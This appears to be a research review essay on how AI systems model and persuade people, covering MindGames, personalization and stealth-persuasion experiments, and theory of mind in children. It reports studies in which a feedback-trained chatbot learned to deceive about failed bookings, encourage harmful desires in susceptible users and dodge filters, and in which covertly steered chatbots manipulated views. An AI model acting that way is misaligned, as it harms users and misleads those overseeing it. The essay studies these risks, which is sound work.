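A persuader chats with a target, who must choose one of three proposals, and wins if the target picks the one the persuader prefers. Each proposal may raise or lower three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

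Suppose the target likes all three things, so each increase adds a point to a proposal's score and each decrease subtracts one. The persuader wants proposal A. The table adds numbers to an example that Moore and colleagues describe, with a question mark beside each effect the target doesn't know at first.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Target's score at first | After two disclosures | After all four |
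|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 (?) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1 (?) | +1 (?) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 (?) | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C. To win, the persuader should disclose that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, and say nothing about B. A persuader who reveals everything loses, because the target then prefers B. Praising only A also fails, because it leaves A and C tied at 1, and the program playing the target keeps its earlier choice in a tie.

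Every game has this structure, in which two of the nine facts have to come out and two others have to stay hidden. If a persuader makes n disclosures at random, the chance of winning is

(7/9)^n × [1 − 2 × (6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance that neither harmful fact comes out, and the bracketed term is the chance that both useful facts do, given that neither harmful one does. The result peaks at 7.5% when n is 6.

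Moore and colleagues call this persuasion, but the winning move is close to manipulation. The persuader uses only true statements to steer the target away from the proposal the target would like best, as in the plane crash example.

### Finding out and working out

In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the proposal with the highest score. It accepted whatever it was told about the proposals as true and answered questions truthfully, but it gave no information unless asked, and rhetoric had no effect on it. The persuader could see the target's information and preferences in half the games and had to ask about them in the rest. The table shows the win rates of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human persuaders in this experiment and in two later ones with human targets.

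| Target | Persuader | Target's mind hidden | Target's mind revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | Humans | 29% | 22% |
| People playing assigned roles | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People playing assigned roles | Humans | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | Humans | 37% | 54% |

Each percentage for games against the program is based on about 200 games, and the human results come from the 124 people in the 2025 study. When o3 had to find out what the target thought, it did no better than chance. It disclosed an average of 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5 for people, and asked fewer questions than they did. In one published transcript, o3 disclosed four facts before asking what the program cared about. It then claimed that one effect was a "10-point swing," although the game specifies only whether something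 goes up, goes down or stays the same.

People did no better when they could see what the target thought. Moore and colleagues suggest that the game requires both finding out what the target thinks and working out which facts would change its choice. People are reasonably good at the first skill but struggle with the second, and the reverse is true of o3. GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap in the hide-and-seek experiments.

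Other factors may have made the hidden condition difficult for o3. Moore and colleagues mention limits on memory and multi-step planning, and a conversation partner that gave none of the usual cues. They also used another language model to detect questions and disclosures, and its mistakes could have affected the game.

o3 is also an old model. OpenAI released it in April 2025, and there appear to be no published MindGames results for anything newer. There was little sign of progress up to that point, since o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model, had also failed to clearly beat chance when the target's mind was hidden, despite winning 78% of games when it was revealed. But GPT-5 later outperformed people at tasks that require getting someone to believe something, so o3's 6% is probably a poor guide to what current models can do.

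### Human targets are easier

In the second experiment, people replaced the program as the target. The researchers told them what to value and paid them a dollar for each game in which they chose the best proposal for those values. When the target's mind was hidden from o3, it won 51% of these games and asked an average of only 0.4 questions.

Moore and colleagues then checked what the program would have chosen given the same information. It would have picked o3's proposal in only 2% of those games. Still, o3 does not seem to have talked people into bad decisions, since almost nobody chose a worse proposal than the program would have, and 19% of the choices were better.

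o3 persuaded people without much planning theory of mind partly because people are easier to sway than the program and give the persuader more help. If a persuader mentions only that A speeds up development, A and C are tied, and a person may go along with A because they lose nothing by doing so. People also volunteered what they wanted, for instance by asking which option would do most for the environment.

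The third experiment used people's own values, estimated from a survey. Persuaders could succeed by changing what someone cared about as well as what they knew. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. The model won 94% of games when it could see the person's survey answers.

The 94% figure represents 17 wins in 18 games. The researchers excluded games in which the target's first choice did not match their values, which removed 182 of 413 games from the second experiment and 224 of 422 from the third. When the target's mind was hidden, o3's lead over human persuaders was not statistically significant in either experiment. Its improvement from 43% to 94% was significant, but not when the researchers included the excluded games.

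These results could mean that persuasion does not need a model of the person, since o3 won about half its games against people without asking them much. They could also mean that a good model would make AI systems even more persuasive, once they can build one themselves. Both could be true. The comparison between hidden and revealed minds bears directly on the second possibility. It comes close to the test of the causal claim proposed at the start, because only the information about the person changes. Revealing that information raised o3's success rate in all three experiments, though only the result with the program is solid. In the role-playing experiment, the data are consistent with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 35 percentage points.

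### What personal data adds

MindGames gives the persuader exactly the facts it needs to win. Real persuaders are more likely to know a person's age, job or political party, and study results differ on how much such data helps.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the most favorable results. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, messages that ChatGPT had matched to the recipient's psychological profile were significantly more influential than non-personalized messages.

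*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people held short online debates with GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this data than when it was a human without it.

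The 81.2% increase in the odds combines the effect of personal data with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Researchers sometimes cite it as the benefit of personalization, as *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) does. GPT-4 without personal data raised the odds by 21.9%, though that could have been chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so adding personal data raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%.

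Even that estimate is uncertain. The original paper described the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data as significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error. The corrected gain is 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. If the two versions competed and one was more persuasive, it would be the personalized one about 60% of the time, with a plausible range of 49% to 69%.

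A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a small but clear benefit from personalization. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their written reasons for it. The researchers also trained models on such data together with demographic and political facts about the participants. The table compares the average benefit of personalization with the effects of other changes, in points on a 100-point agreement scale.

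| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation for training | 1.59 |
| A prompt to give facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.29 |
| Selecting replies with a model that predicts belief change | 2.32 |

No personalization method added more than one point. Some psychological strategies, including reframing an issue in moral terms the listener would accept, did worse than the basic prompt.

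The last row also involves an opponent model, in the broad sense. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a separate model predicted which would change the person's mind most, given the conversation so far. That model had learned from thousands of other people, like the learner models that steered people in laboratory tasks. Choosing replies this way helped open models much more than models from leading developers, which gained only 0.63 points on average. Part of the benefit may have come from choosing replies that contained more facts. Still, predicting how people in general would react helped these open models more than information about the individual did.

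### Why the studies disagree

Some studies measure whether people find a message persuasive, and others measure whether it changes their minds. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, for example, found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the advertisements matched their personalities. But *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that people can think better of a message without changing their attitudes. Similarly, in the charitable giving experiments that *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews, changing a chatbot's personality or emotional tone affected people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change what they donated.

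The type of information matters too. Demographic facts barely improved the predictions of digital twins in some studies, so there is little reason to expect them to improve arguments much. Hackenburg and Margetts had found no benefit from tailoring political messages to demographics, but their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) describes that result as probably a lower bound. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results are better evidence of the value of demographic data than of the value of understanding someone.

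Experiments that give a model personal data before a conversation can understate how much knowing a person's mind helps it persuade them. The comparison model lacks that data, but it still reads what the person writes and may learn within a few messages why they oppose a policy. The experiment therefore measures only the benefit of knowing those reasons in advance. The benefit of learning them during the conversation could be larger than the 0.43-point effect, but these experiments did not isolate it.

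Personalization may also affect people in ways that a single conversation can't show. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice daily for five days. Those whose model drew on earlier conversations or a survey differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. If a personalized model gets people to tell it more, it could gain influence over time without making any one message more convincing.

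### Training a persuader to track its listener

A developer could also train a model to use estimates of what the listener thinks. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) did this with small language models of 3 billion parameters. Before each message, the persuader lists three objections the listener might have, and a separate predictor estimates from the conversation how strongly the listener agrees with each one. The persuader receives these estimates and learns by trial and error, earning a reward when the listener's agreement with the main claim increases.

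The researchers compared several versions of a persuader built on the model Qwen 2.5. The figures are average changes in agreement, in percentage points, across three sets of topics.

| Version | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 8.4 |
| Trained by trial and error, no model of the listener | 14.7 |
| Trained with the list of objections only | 11.9 |
| Trained with objections and estimated attitudes | 19.2 |
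| Trained with objections and the listener's true attitudes | 19.4 |

The estimates were nearly as useful as the truth. Giving the persuader a list of objections without an estimate of which ones the listener held was worse than giving it no list, perhaps because it used its messages to answer objections the listener didn't have. The information also helped only after training. When the researchers gave the same information to the untrained model, the model's score fell slightly, to 8.2.

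The benefit grew in longer conversations. After ten turns, the full version had changed the listener's agreement by 10.6 points more than the version with no model of the listener. That fits the idea that modeling the listener helps most once the persuader has used up the standard arguments.

This is good evidence for the causal claim, with the large qualification that all the listeners were language models. The persuader was trained against one of them, and its results were less consistent against others. Against a Llama model, it did slightly worse than the version trained without a model of the listener. Han and colleagues also had people read the conversations and guess the listener's final opinion. The guesses matched the opinion the listener reported 78% of the time. This shows that the reported opinions were plausible, but it doesn't show that the same arguments would persuade a person.

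### Why AI beats expert persuaders

The best evidence that AI can persuade without knowing much about a person comes from comparisons with human experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and several groups of people argue for British policies in text chats. Neither side knew the person they were persuading. The table shows how many percentage points each group moved opinions compared with an unrelated chat, and how many more points AI moved them.

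| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The expert debaters helped choose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second round, 43 of them spent another eight hours practicing against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

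The AI lost its advantage and exactly tied with coached debaters when the researchers limited its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Human persuaders relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or open questions in 71% of their conversations, but they were no more persuasive in those conversations than persuaders who relied on facts.

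One of several explanations Hackenburg and colleagues offer for why more claims persuade more people is that a longer list is more likely to include an argument the person responds to. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being such an argument. Twelve claims would then include at least one 46% of the time, and 37 claims would 85% of the time. A persuader with a perfect model of the person would need only one claim. If this explanation is right, making more claims can substitute for opponent modeling, and a model of the person matters most when the persuader can't send much text.

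Knowing a person's mind also matters when saying more can backfire. In MindGames, disclosing one fact too many loses the game. In the policy chats, a weak argument presumably did little harm to the AI's case, since the person could ignore it. A seller who needs to keep a customer from thinking about a competitor's product faces a situation more like MindGames.

These experiments did not vary what the AI knew about people, so they can't show how much it tailored its arguments during the chat. People felt less understood by the slower AI, but their ratings of its arguments and of how much they learned fell more.

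AI also outperformed human canvassers when real money was involved, though the stakes were small. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months later. AI's effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

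### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a chosen topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for the topic to come up. They built an app like ChatGPT and had people use it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 users to groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

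Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the one overt conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the stealth persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by about 21.

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people. Only a third of the stealth group saw it mention basic income in the first five weeks, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Even with these additions, the chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned.

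Lack of opportunity explains only part of the gap, though. Being in the stealth group raised a person's chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had been persuaded as much as people were by the overt conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18, five times what Velez and colleagues found. The stealth arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one.

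The comparison favors the overt conversation because people answered the survey immediately afterward, while a stealth argument might have been weeks old and largely forgotten by the time of the survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14, about two fifths of the overt effect. Velez and colleagues warn that this estimate is only suggestive, since people chose what to talk about.

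This chatbot had more opportunity to learn about people than the persuaders in most other experiments. It had weeks of contact with them, and the researchers had asked those who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their usual assistant. It also had each person's position on basic income. Even so, it did not have a large effect. The study did not vary how much personal information the chatbot had, so it can't show whether the information helped.

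Staying unnoticed also depends partly on opponent modeling, because the chatbot has to judge when a remark will seem natural to a particular person. The chatbot was only moderately good at this. People in the stealth group were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. A company could make the chatbot push harder, but Velez and colleagues expect that users would then be more likely to notice.

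Covert persuasion worked better when people were already discussing the subject. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid users to talk with the chatbot about social media and secretly told it to present social media favorably to some of them. Those users' attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A purchasing manager who asks a sales agent about machine parts raises the subject herself, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up.

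## When does an AI that can model people go on to exploit them?

In most of the experiments described so far, AI systems influenced people because researchers told them to or rewarded them for it. Velez and colleagues, for example, instructed the stealth chatbot to argue against people's views on basic income. The ability to model people well does not by itself lead a system to exploit them. A system may exploit people because it was instructed to or because its training rewarded exploitation, even if the developer never intended that.

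### Teaching children to lie

Most children start passing false-belief tests like the one about Sally's marble at age four or five. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues tested whether teaching children to understand false beliefs earlier would lead them to deceive. A child hid a candy under one of two cups while an experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where the candy was and chose whichever cup the child pointed to, so the child could win the candy only by lying.

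Researchers selected 42 children, all about three years old, who had told the truth in each of ten rounds, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*. They randomly assigned the children to six sessions of either theory-of-mind training or unrelated tasks. In one theory-of-mind exercise, children discovered that a pencil box had something else inside, and then had to work out what a person who hadn't looked would expect to find. Afterward, the children trained in theory of mind lied in about 6 of 10 rounds and the control group in fewer than 2, South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015) reports. The difference lasted more than a month.

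The experiment is good evidence that theory of mind can cause lying. But the children already wanted the candy, and the experimenter believed whatever they said, so the training probably supplied the one thing they lacked. It may also have taught them more than theory of mind. An adult who shows a child a misleading pencil box is playing a small trick, and some children may have concluded that tricks were allowed in the game.

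Outside such experiments, the connection is weak. Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a correlation of 0.23 between theory of mind and lying. With a correlation that size, if two children were chosen at random, the one with the better theory of mind would also score higher on lying only about 57% of the time. The correlation was strongest for keeping up a lie and weakest for lying spontaneously. Theory of mind therefore seems more closely related to how well children lie than to whether they choose to.

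It is also unclear which part of theory of mind matters. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 young children three times, about four months apart. Understanding that people want different things predicted how the children's lying developed, as did understanding that people know only what they have had a chance to learn, but understanding false beliefs did not. Lying also predicted later progress in one part of theory of mind, so children may get better at understanding people partly by trying to fool them.

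Better theory of mind can be associated with more honest behavior. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* cites a study in which preschoolers who scored higher on theory of mind were less likely to cheat in a guessing game.

### Do manipulative adults read minds better?

Psychologists use "Machiavellianism" to mean a cynical, calculating readiness to deceive and exploit others. If skill at modeling people led to manipulation, highly Machiavellian people should be unusually good at cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what others think and feel without necessarily sharing their feelings.

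Machiavellian people are mostly not better than others at reading minds. According to the review *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad*, about 80% of studies report a negative correlation between Machiavellianism and cognitive empathy, usually small or moderate. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a meta-analysis of 14 studies with 5,328 participants, also describes consistent deficits in cognitive empathy among Machiavellian people. Older research was more divided. *What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?* cites one study that found no correlation between Machiavellianism and theory of mind in adults, another that found a negative one, and several that suggested Machiavellians were excellent mind readers.

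The results for psychopathy are similar. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) found that interpersonal and emotional traits, including manipulativeness and callousness, are associated with worse performance than an impulsive, antisocial lifestyle is. Narcissism is a partial exception, because more than half the studies in the cognitive empathy review found a positive correlation. General intelligence doesn't explain who manipulates either. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found no meaningful relationship between intelligence and any of these three traits.

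These studies measure whether people have manipulative personalities, not whether they succeed at manipulation. A person can use standard tricks without reading people well, and those who do read people well may be able to get what they want honestly.

I think the findings on children and adults are compatible. The three-year-olds couldn't lie effectively because they didn't understand false beliefs. Nearly all adults understand them well enough to lie, so whether they lie depends mainly on other things, such as what they want and whether they care about the other person. If AI systems are similar, modeling skill matters most when a system first acquires it, and further improvements are little help in predicting how the system will behave. Current models can pass false-belief tests, so they are probably past that stage.

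The effect sizes don't transfer to machines. Children want candy and adults want money or status before any experiment begins, and both usually have some sympathy for others and some fear of getting caught. A language model's inclinations come from its training and instructions, which can vary much more than human upbringing.

### Training on users' approval

A company that trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings is trying to make it more helpful, but the chatbot can also earn a thumbs-up by flattering or deceiving someone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training would do to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already undergone safety training.

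Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained the chatbot to make its best-rated replies more likely and its worst-rated replies less likely, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot. They chose four settings where they expected problems.

| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful desire, such as using drugs | Encourage it |
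| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks about politics | Agree, even with extreme views |

When all the simulated users rewarded such behavior, it appeared within a few rounds of training. In the first setting, Williams and colleagues made only some of the users susceptible. Background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Results were similar when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

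To see why 2% is enough, suppose ordinary users rate good advice +1 and harmful encouragement −1, and susceptible users give the opposite ratings.

| Chatbot's behavior | Ordinary users (98%) | Susceptible users (2%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | +1 | −1 | 0.96 |
| Encouragement for everyone | −1 | +1 | −0.96 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | +1 | +1 | 1.00 |

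Treating the two groups differently adds only 0.04 points, but nothing in the ratings discourages it. The chatbot must identify susceptible users accurately, because it loses 2 points for each ordinary user it mistakes for a susceptible one. Even if it identifies every susceptible user, targeting them yields a net gain only if it misjudges fewer than 1 in 49 ordinary users. If susceptible users were rarer, it would need to be even more accurate. Better opponent modeling can therefore change what training rewards, because it makes smaller groups of people worth exploiting.

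Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. In this example, an evaluator who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users. Williams and colleagues found that, with 2% of users susceptible, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

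Two remedies had limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded to steering users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to catch.

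Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it sometimes described manipulating the user for their own good. This looks like intent in the modest sense that Carroll and colleagues proposed, since the reasoning connects the reply to its effect on the person. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer, and Williams and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion.

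The study's main weakness is that it involved no real users. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad behavior, and they concede that the feedback in the third setting was unrealistic. The harmful behavior also emerged in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it is not limited to one small model. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which found similar effects with real people in less serious situations. In that study, training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right.

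A less extreme version of the problem has since reached the public in a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the flattery. The episode suggests that user ratings can encourage flattery in a real product, but it doesn't show that the model singled out susceptible people.

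### Similar reasoning, different behavior

Models can reason about their opponents equally often but treat them very differently. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

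After every round, the game ended with a fixed probability p, which the researchers told the models. This probability determines whether cooperating earns more than defecting. For example, a tit-for-tat opponent cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A game lasts 1/p rounds on average, ignoring the tournaments' 30-round limit, so a player who always cooperates with this opponent earns an average of 3/p points. A player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average of 4 + 1/p. Cooperating earns more if p is below one half. When p is 10%, cooperating earns 30 points on average and defecting earns 14. When p is 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 5.3.

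The models also explained each move. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a sample of these explanations. Among the explanations that both classified the same way, 76.6% of the Gemini models' and 75.3% of the OpenAI models' included a hypothesis about the opponent. The table shows the behavior of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, the newer model from each company.

| How often the model cooperated | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
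|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of the game ending | 85% | 88% |
| 25% chance | 77% | 87% |
| 75% chance | 2% | 96% |
| 25% chance, right after defecting against a cooperator | 13% | 56% |

The third row has the largest gap, but it is weak evidence of exploiting a particular opponent. The game was so short that defecting was the best choice even against a player who would retaliate. Gemini mentioned its opponent in only 44 of 147 classified explanations from that tournament and focused on how soon the game would end.

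The last row is better evidence. It shows what each model did right after it had defected and the other player had cooperated and received nothing. Gemini usually defected again, while GPT-4o mini went back to cooperating more than half the time.

GPT-4o mini's cooperation in the shortest games was a mistake rather than a sign that it was kinder, because Payne and Alloui-Cros had told it and Gemini to maximize their total scores. One of its explanations mentioned the 75% chance of the game ending and then proposed building trust anyway, which made little sense. A more capable OpenAI model might have avoided this mistake. Gemini's defections were consistent with its instructions, so they don't show how it would treat someone if nobody had asked it to win.

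The similar rates of opponent modeling are also rough, because one classifying model counted only explicit hypotheses about the opponent's strategy, while the other counted almost any reaction to earlier moves. Even if two models mention their opponents equally often, one may understand them better. The models are now old, and the researchers ran each tournament only once.

Gemini's behavior also depended heavily on the situation. In a tournament with other language models and a 10% chance of ending, it cooperated 92.5% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in that tournament, was the most forgiving. It returned to cooperation 65% of the time after defecting against a cooperator, compared with 32% for GPT-4o mini and 16% for Gemini.

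The tournaments also used a form of natural selection, giving strategies that scored above average more places in the next phase. In the tournament with the shortest games, Gemini went from 2 of the 24 places to 16 and GPT-4o mini disappeared, although Gemini averaged only 0.04 points more per move (2.21 against 2.17). A company that repeatedly keeps whichever sales agent earns slightly more could in the same way end up with an exploitative one, without training any agent to exploit people.

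### The case for modeling people less

One response to a skill that can become dangerous through misuse or bad training is to build AI systems that don't have it. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, argues for more work on such systems. Their argument about manipulation goes roughly as follows.

1. The first very advanced AI system may differ from its intended design because of bugs or its builders' confusion.
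2. A system's behavior depends on what it knows, and errors can change how it uses that knowledge.
3. A good psychological model of people makes it easier to predict their mistakes, find loopholes they would overlook and anticipate their reactions.
4. A system with such a model is therefore close to being one that manipulates people.
5. If something goes wrong, a system that knows less about people is likely to be less dangerous.

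They also argue that modeling people makes a system's work harder to check. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network, and human reviewers can judge only whether the design looks good to them. A system that knows nothing about the reviewers is unlikely to produce a bad design that happens to fool them, but one that models them can learn what they approve of, just as a student can study old exams instead of the subject.

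As an invented example, suppose half of all designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. If the system's knowledge of reviewers helps it get 60% of its bad designs approved, that chance falls to 60%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

The fourth premise is the crucial one, and experiments since 2019 support it fairly well. Dezfouli and colleagues built selfish and fair trustees that used the same kind of learner model and differed only in their goals. Williams and colleagues turned a safety-trained chatbot into a manipulative one with just a few more rounds of training.

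The fifth premise is weaker, because systems like RaCaS can steer people without a detailed model of them. A system that knows little about people may also harm them by misunderstanding what they want.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models would be difficult. People would have to specify tasks precisely, because they couldn't rely on the system to work out what they meant. The system could still learn something about people from the tasks themselves, since a transit network is for people and even an abstract puzzle contains clues about whoever designed it. They suggest that a system trained in virtual worlds would be less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. Today's language models already learn from enormous amounts of human text, so the practical question is how much more to teach them about people.

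### Helping takes the same skill

The strongest objection to limiting an AI's skill at modeling people is that helpful systems need it too. A tutor must work out what a student has misunderstood, and the Overcooked agents were better partners after practicing with a model of human play. Human supervision also tends to teach a system about its supervisors, so a developer who tried to keep a system from learning about people might have to supervise it less.

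Research on children supports the objection. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, studied 109 preschoolers and found that lying to help someone else was also related to understanding false beliefs. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, gave children aged nine and ten a disappointing gift, such as a garbage bag, and asked how they liked it. They selected 66 who answered truthfully and gave about half of them four lessons in reasoning about the beliefs and intentions of characters in stories. Two weeks after the lessons ended, the trained children averaged 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 2 for telling a polite lie and keeping it up, compared with 0.21 for the control group.

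By six months, both the extra politeness and the improvement in theory of mind had disappeared. Some of the lessons used stories about trickery, including one in which a girl lies to get a friend off a swing, so the children may have learned from the examples as well as from the reasoning. Even a polite lie deliberately creates a false belief, so it counts as deception under Akbulut and colleagues' definition. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan to spare someone's feelings may be doing much the same thing.

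Modeling other people can also protect against exploitation. *Theory-of-mind training improves children’s resistance to being lured away by strangers* (2026) reports that children became harder to lure away after learning to reason about what others think. An AI assistant that models scammers well could similarly warn its user about them.

The ability to model people is still not safe, but removing it would be difficult. A developer can more easily limit what a system knows about the people whose approval it seeks. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the particular paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can't tailor a trick to that person. It can still learn tricks that work on most annotators.

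## How could tests of opponent modeling inform evaluations of manipulation?

Developers can measure a model's skill at modeling people even if they can't remove it. Current evaluations of manipulation record the tactics a model uses and how people's beliefs and choices change, but not how well the model understood the people it was talking to. Tests of opponent modeling could measure that understanding. They would also be easier to run ethically, because honest persuasion requires the same understanding and so could be used to test it. No one yet knows whether the scores would predict manipulation, and finding out would take a large study.

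### What evaluations measure now

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published nine experiments with a total of 10,101 participants. Each experiment covered one domain (public policy, finance or health) in one country (the UK, the US or India).

Participants first marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In finance, for example, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one. About two thirds then discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, while the rest turned over cards with written arguments. Both the model and the cards favored one side. Participants then gave their view again and decided whether to commit part of a small bonus, by donating it to a campaign group, investing it or spending it on a trial of a food supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were made up, and the researchers told participants so afterward.

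The model received one of two sets of instructions, both of which gave it a hidden goal. Explicit steering also told it to use particular manipulative tactics, while non-explicit steering told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. The table gives two of the four outcomes. The "switched sides" rows include only people whose first answer was opposite the side the model or cards favored.

| Outcome | Domain | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
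|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched sides | Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched sides | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money | Public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money | Finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money | Health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In finance, the odds of switching sides were 3.4 times as high with explicit steering as with cards, compared with 2.1 times in public policy and 1.4 times in health. The effects on money were smaller, and only the finance result was statistically clear. Even that result is hard to interpret, because participants were investing in the strategy they had just chosen, and the conversation may just have made them more confident.

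In health, non-explicit steering did no better than the cards, and it did significantly worse at strengthening views people already held. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training made its conversations about health duller. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

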